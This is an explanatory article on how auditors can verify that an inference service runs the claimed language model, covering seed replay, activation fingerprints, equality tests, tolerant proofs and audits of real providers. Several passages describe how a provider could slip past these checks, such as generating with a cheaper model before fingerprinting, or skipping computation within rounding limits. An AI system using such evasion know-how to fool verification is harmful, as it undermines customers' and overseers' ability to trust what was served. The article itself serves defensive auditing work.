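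Many engines choose a token by the Gumbel-Max method. For each candidate token, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, multiply it by the temperature, and add it to the token's logit. They then pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the random numbers and predict the choice almost as reliably as under greedy decoding.

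The check, called Token-DiFR, has five steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the weights, number format, temperature, sampling rule and seed.
2. The provider generates a reply in the usual way.
3. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill, which gives the logits at every position.
4. The auditor adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total. The score for that position is the gap between this total and the total of the provider's token, or zero if the two tokens are the same.
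5. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

For example, suppose the trusted copy gives "Queens" a logit of 20.0 and "New York" 19.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 20.3 and 20.6, so the auditor expects "New York". If the provider returned "Queens", the score is the difference between the totals, 0.3. If rounding can move a total by a few tenths, it could explain a score of 0.3 but not a score of 5.

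The auditor runs the trusted copy on the provider's own text, so one changed token doesn't invalidate the comparison of later ones. Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, but over 95% often match even with minor misconfigurations, so the auditor needs many tokens to distinguish the two cases.

The researchers tested this on replies from three models, using about a million tokens per configuration. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation) for detecting three changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

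| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An auditor who publishes accusations needs a low rate of false alarms. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the score for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell from 0.9993 to 0.977, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Reaching 1.000 took 1,000 tokens. The temperature change was undetectable by this standard even with 10,000 tokens.

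### How honest noise hides a real change

The temperature change is hard to detect because some honest runs of this model differ more from the trusted copy than a run with the changed temperature does. The next table shows the score that only 1% of tokens exceeded, leaving out tokens that the trusted copy's sampling filter would have excluded. The trusted copy ran in vLLM on an H200 GPU.

| How the provider ran the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
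|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the trusted copy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One A100 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Hugging Face software | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.04 | 1.35 |

For the dense Llama model, every change is distinguishable from the honest runs. For the mixture-of-experts model, the unquantized Hugging Face run looks less faithful than 4-bit quantization by this measure. The type of GPU alone can't explain the A100 figure, because four A100s working together gave only 0.10. Different kernels or choices of experts may have contributed.

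The researchers left the Hugging Face run out of their standard set of honest runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They argue that there can be real differences between implementations and that users have to decide which to accept. This is reasonable, but the detection rates for this model therefore depend partly on that decision. When the auditor used the same GPU type, GPU count and engine as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

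Fixing the seed also makes some deliberate cheating harder. A simpler check measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average. A provider running a quantized model can pass that check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, but the same adjustment didn't work against Token-DiFR.

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only for open models. They also need the provider's sampling procedure and seed, unless they ask for greedy replies. If they check only greedy replies, a dishonest provider could run the correct model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

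### Fingerprints of activations

An auditor can detect smaller changes by comparing activations than by comparing tokens. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider records the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state at every 32nd generated token and encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial. The auditor recomputes the same hidden states by prefill and compares them with the provider's record.

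The auditor rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, the mantissas may differ by 10 steps on average, which is about 4% to 8% of each number. The researchers set these limits from measured errors:

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Different GPU types or GPU counts | at most 20 |
| Different attention kernels | at most 28 |
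| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analyzing the honest runs, which weakens the result, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The gap is much narrower for smaller changes. FP8 and BF16 inference differ so little by this measure that they think reliable detection might require the provider and verifier to use the same devices and attention kernels. They didn't test compressed caches, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

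A provider could also generate the reply with a small model and then run the large model's prefill over it to produce genuine fingerprints. This would save money, because prefill costs less than decoding. Fingerprints therefore show that the large model processed the text, but not that it generated it.

The same weakness applies to Activation-DiFR, a related method in *DiFR* that compresses the whole hidden state by random projection. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, so an auditor could use it together with the token check. Both fingerprint methods require the auditor to rerun the model on a GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic alternative in which the customer checks short proofs about selected layers. For LLaMA-2, this added about 1% to the provider's running time.

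### Comparing samples of text

When a provider offers no seed or activations, an auditor can still collect many replies and compare them with replies from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the replies with a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution.

Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

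average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with samples from the trusted copy alone.

For example, suppose each reply is one token. The trusted copy chooses A or B with equal probability, and the service chooses A 60% of the time and B otherwise. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.50, two service replies with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.50. The result is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

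In general, if the probability of A changes by d, the result is 2d². A shift of 0.1 percentage points, which rounding might cause, gives only 0.000002. Squaring makes the test tolerant of rounding, but it also makes small deliberate changes harder to detect. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the expected result is a hundredth of what full substitution would give.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with quantized weights and on models with a watermark, a bias in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. They used 25 prompts, with an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Power was much lower for telling FP16 from full precision, which suits an auditor who wants to ignore rounding. The test also detected light fine-tuning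 more than half the time.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same kind of test. The test's power stayed below 20% for 8-bit versions of smaller models. Text classifiers did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7% on 8-bit versions of four models. The median of 77.4% is therefore a poor predictor of how well any particular audit will work.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to the tools a model chooses to call, using a version of the test that can detect any difference in those choices given enough samples. But rounding makes the distributions of two honest services slightly different, so a test of exact equality would eventually reject both. An auditor with a very large sample should instead test whether the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance, as in the definition from Zhou and colleagues.

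### Proofs with a tolerance

Replays and fingerprints require the weights, which the developers of closed models don't share. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret parts, but earlier systems only prove calculations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The deployed service uses floating point, so an honest provider's reply may differ from the reply of the version in the proof.

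*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that allow for rounding. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. The engine then runs as usual while software records intermediate results. Afterward, the provider generates a proof about randomly selected parts of the calculation.

The proof recomputes each piece from the inputs that the engine actually used and checks that the result matches the engine's within a tolerance. Rounding errors therefore don't build up from layer to layer, and the tolerance only has to cover the rounding in one operation. In calibration runs on five models, about 3.8 million checks produced no false rejections.

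The 3.8 million successful checks are reassuring, but they are too few to confirm Song's target of at most about one failed proof per million honest responses. One proof can involve 315 samples, so even if all the checks were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above roughly one response in 4,000. The rest of the assurance comes from a mathematical bound, which holds if the kernels round as the provider declared.

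The default settings let through responses in which just under half the computation is wrong, measured by compute, or just under half the tokens break the sampling rule. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The scheme takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples, and a proof then takes 6.6 times as much computation.

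Song chose these defaults because the most likely forms of cheating affect most of the computation. Sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece wrong. But a provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every reply would pass.

A provider could skip some computation and still stay within the tolerance allowed for rounding. Attention gives many tokens in a long text almost no weight, and skipping them changes the result no more than rounding does. On Qwen3-4B with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider could avoid 34% to 55% of the computation this way, or 19% to 37% if the proof also checks the total attention weight. These are upper limits, because they assume the provider knows in advance which tokens to skip. The replies might be just as good, but customers would be paying for computation the provider skipped.

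The method is also far from practical for large models. Generating one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time, although checking a proof of that size takes about 10 milliseconds.

### Faults and differences in real services

In September 2025, Anthropic investigated reports that its Claude models were giving worse answers. According to the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the root causes by September 12 and put a fix in place for each. They also found that one of the problems affected Claude Opus 3. The company closed the incident on September 17.

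According to *DiFR*, one of the causes was a bug in the inference service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Rounding doesn't produce errors like these, because in an English sentence a Thai character is almost never close in probability to the most likely token. Checking the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the software that used them.

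Differences between providers of the same open model are also often too large for rounding to explain. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. A service passed if it matched either the full-precision or the FP16 version of the published weights. Eleven failed, though a 1% false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one failure on average. The services that passed came from several companies with their own servers and software, so ordinary differences between serving stacks don't usually cause a failure.

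Some of the failures were very large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as that model differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its replies were less varied than expected, which could result from a different sampling rule as well as from a different model. Only two of the companies had disclosed optimizations that would change the output. (One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. They report that the company did not see the work before publication.)

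*DiFR* describes a smaller check, in November 2025, of five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected each service's greedy replies to 2,000 prompts and replayed them.

| Provider | Result compared with the researchers' own runs |
|---|---|
| Groq | between BF16 and an 8-bit KV cache |
| Silicon Flow | close to FP8, as advertised |
| Cerebras, DeepInfra | further from BF16; both used an older prompt template |
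| Hyperbolic | further from BF16, with no cause identified |

The older template probably explains much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra, because it changes the tokens the model receives for the same user question. The researchers don't treat it as evidence of lower quality, but a developer comparing benchmark scores would still need to know about it.

More recent results suggest that such differences persist. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favorite color, in four languages. The answers were far from random, and the most common answer to a question typically had a 71% share. The pattern of answers therefore works as a fingerprint of the model. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the answers differed beyond the range Bruckner found between different models.

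The full battery of questions has an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at one threshold it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and wrongly accepts 7.3% of mismatches. If the 34 comparisons had the same error rate, two or three false alarms would be unsurprising, but ten alarms are harder to dismiss. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden prompt, a different sampling rule or another model. The whole survey of 326,000 replies cost only $34.44, so the test is useful for deciding which services to examine more closely.

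### What the rules require

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, the risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and China's rules for generative AI. None requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning. But a developer could comply with both and still leave customers unable to tell whether the version they use is the one that was tested.

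Customers can do little about this alone. Of the 50 defenses Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only model equality testing can check the served model without the provider's cooperation, and it needs reference weights. For a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's replies with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change but can't show whether the original version was the one the developer tested.

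Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, in which the processor certifies what software it has loaded. Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Such a certificate could show that a server loaded the right weights and the approved program, but it would not reveal a bug in that program. Song objects that this approach requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer.

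### Do test results carry over?

Developers can reasonably argue that test results carry over from one serving path to another, because rounding noise is small and mostly doesn't push results in a consistent direction. Benchmark averages barely change with server load, and batching changed only about 0.16% of safety labels after correction for scoring errors. Safety tests have larger uncertainties than this. If a model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful prompts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, more than four times the effect of batching even if every changed label went the same way.

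They can also argue that a refusal that rounding can overturn was never secure, because the model was almost as likely to comply and, at a nonzero temperature, would sometimes have done so on any server. Repeating the test on every combination of GPU, batch size and kernel would be impossible, and sampling several replies and rephrasing the prompt would reveal the weakness much more reliably.

The opposing argument is that the serving stack is part of the system, so developers should test the system as served. Users interact with the weights combined with a template, hidden instructions, a sampling rule, monitors and a serving engine, and a fault in any of these can change the behavior. An argument about small, unbiased noise doesn't cover Anthropic's sampling bug, the older templates or the 11 failed services. Some numerical error is biased, since shared scales and full experts can shift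 results systematically. A monitor can also read the wrong tensor while the replies look normal.

If a serving change adds one dangerous reply per million requests, a test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 extra dangerous replies in that time.

Testing the model as served also has limits. The computation path changes with traffic, so a test on a quiet night may not represent a busy afternoon. Developers also have to do much of their safety testing before release, when there is no real traffic.

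Both arguments can be right because they apply to different situations. If two services differ only in rounding, the evidence supports applying average results from one to the other, at least for dense models in the usual 16-bit formats. The evidence is weaker for rare behaviors, mixture-of-experts models and monitors with strict thresholds. But someone has to establish that only rounding differs, and a matching model name or set of weights is not enough to show that.

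Developers can check this much more easily than outsiders because they have the weights, the seeds and the logs. Each time they change the engine, the hardware or the number format, they could replay a sample of production replies through the configuration they tested. Ten thousand tokens were enough to detect an 8-bit cache even in the difficult mixture-of-experts case, and replaying that many would cost a few cents at a few dollars per million tokens.

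The replay should start from the user's original request rather than from the logged tokens. If the production template is wrong, the logged tokens contain the same mistake, and the two runs will match despite it. Developers who use activation monitors would also need to save the monitor's live scores and compare them. Sending part of the safety test through the public service would cover what the replay leaves out, such as hidden instructions and filters.
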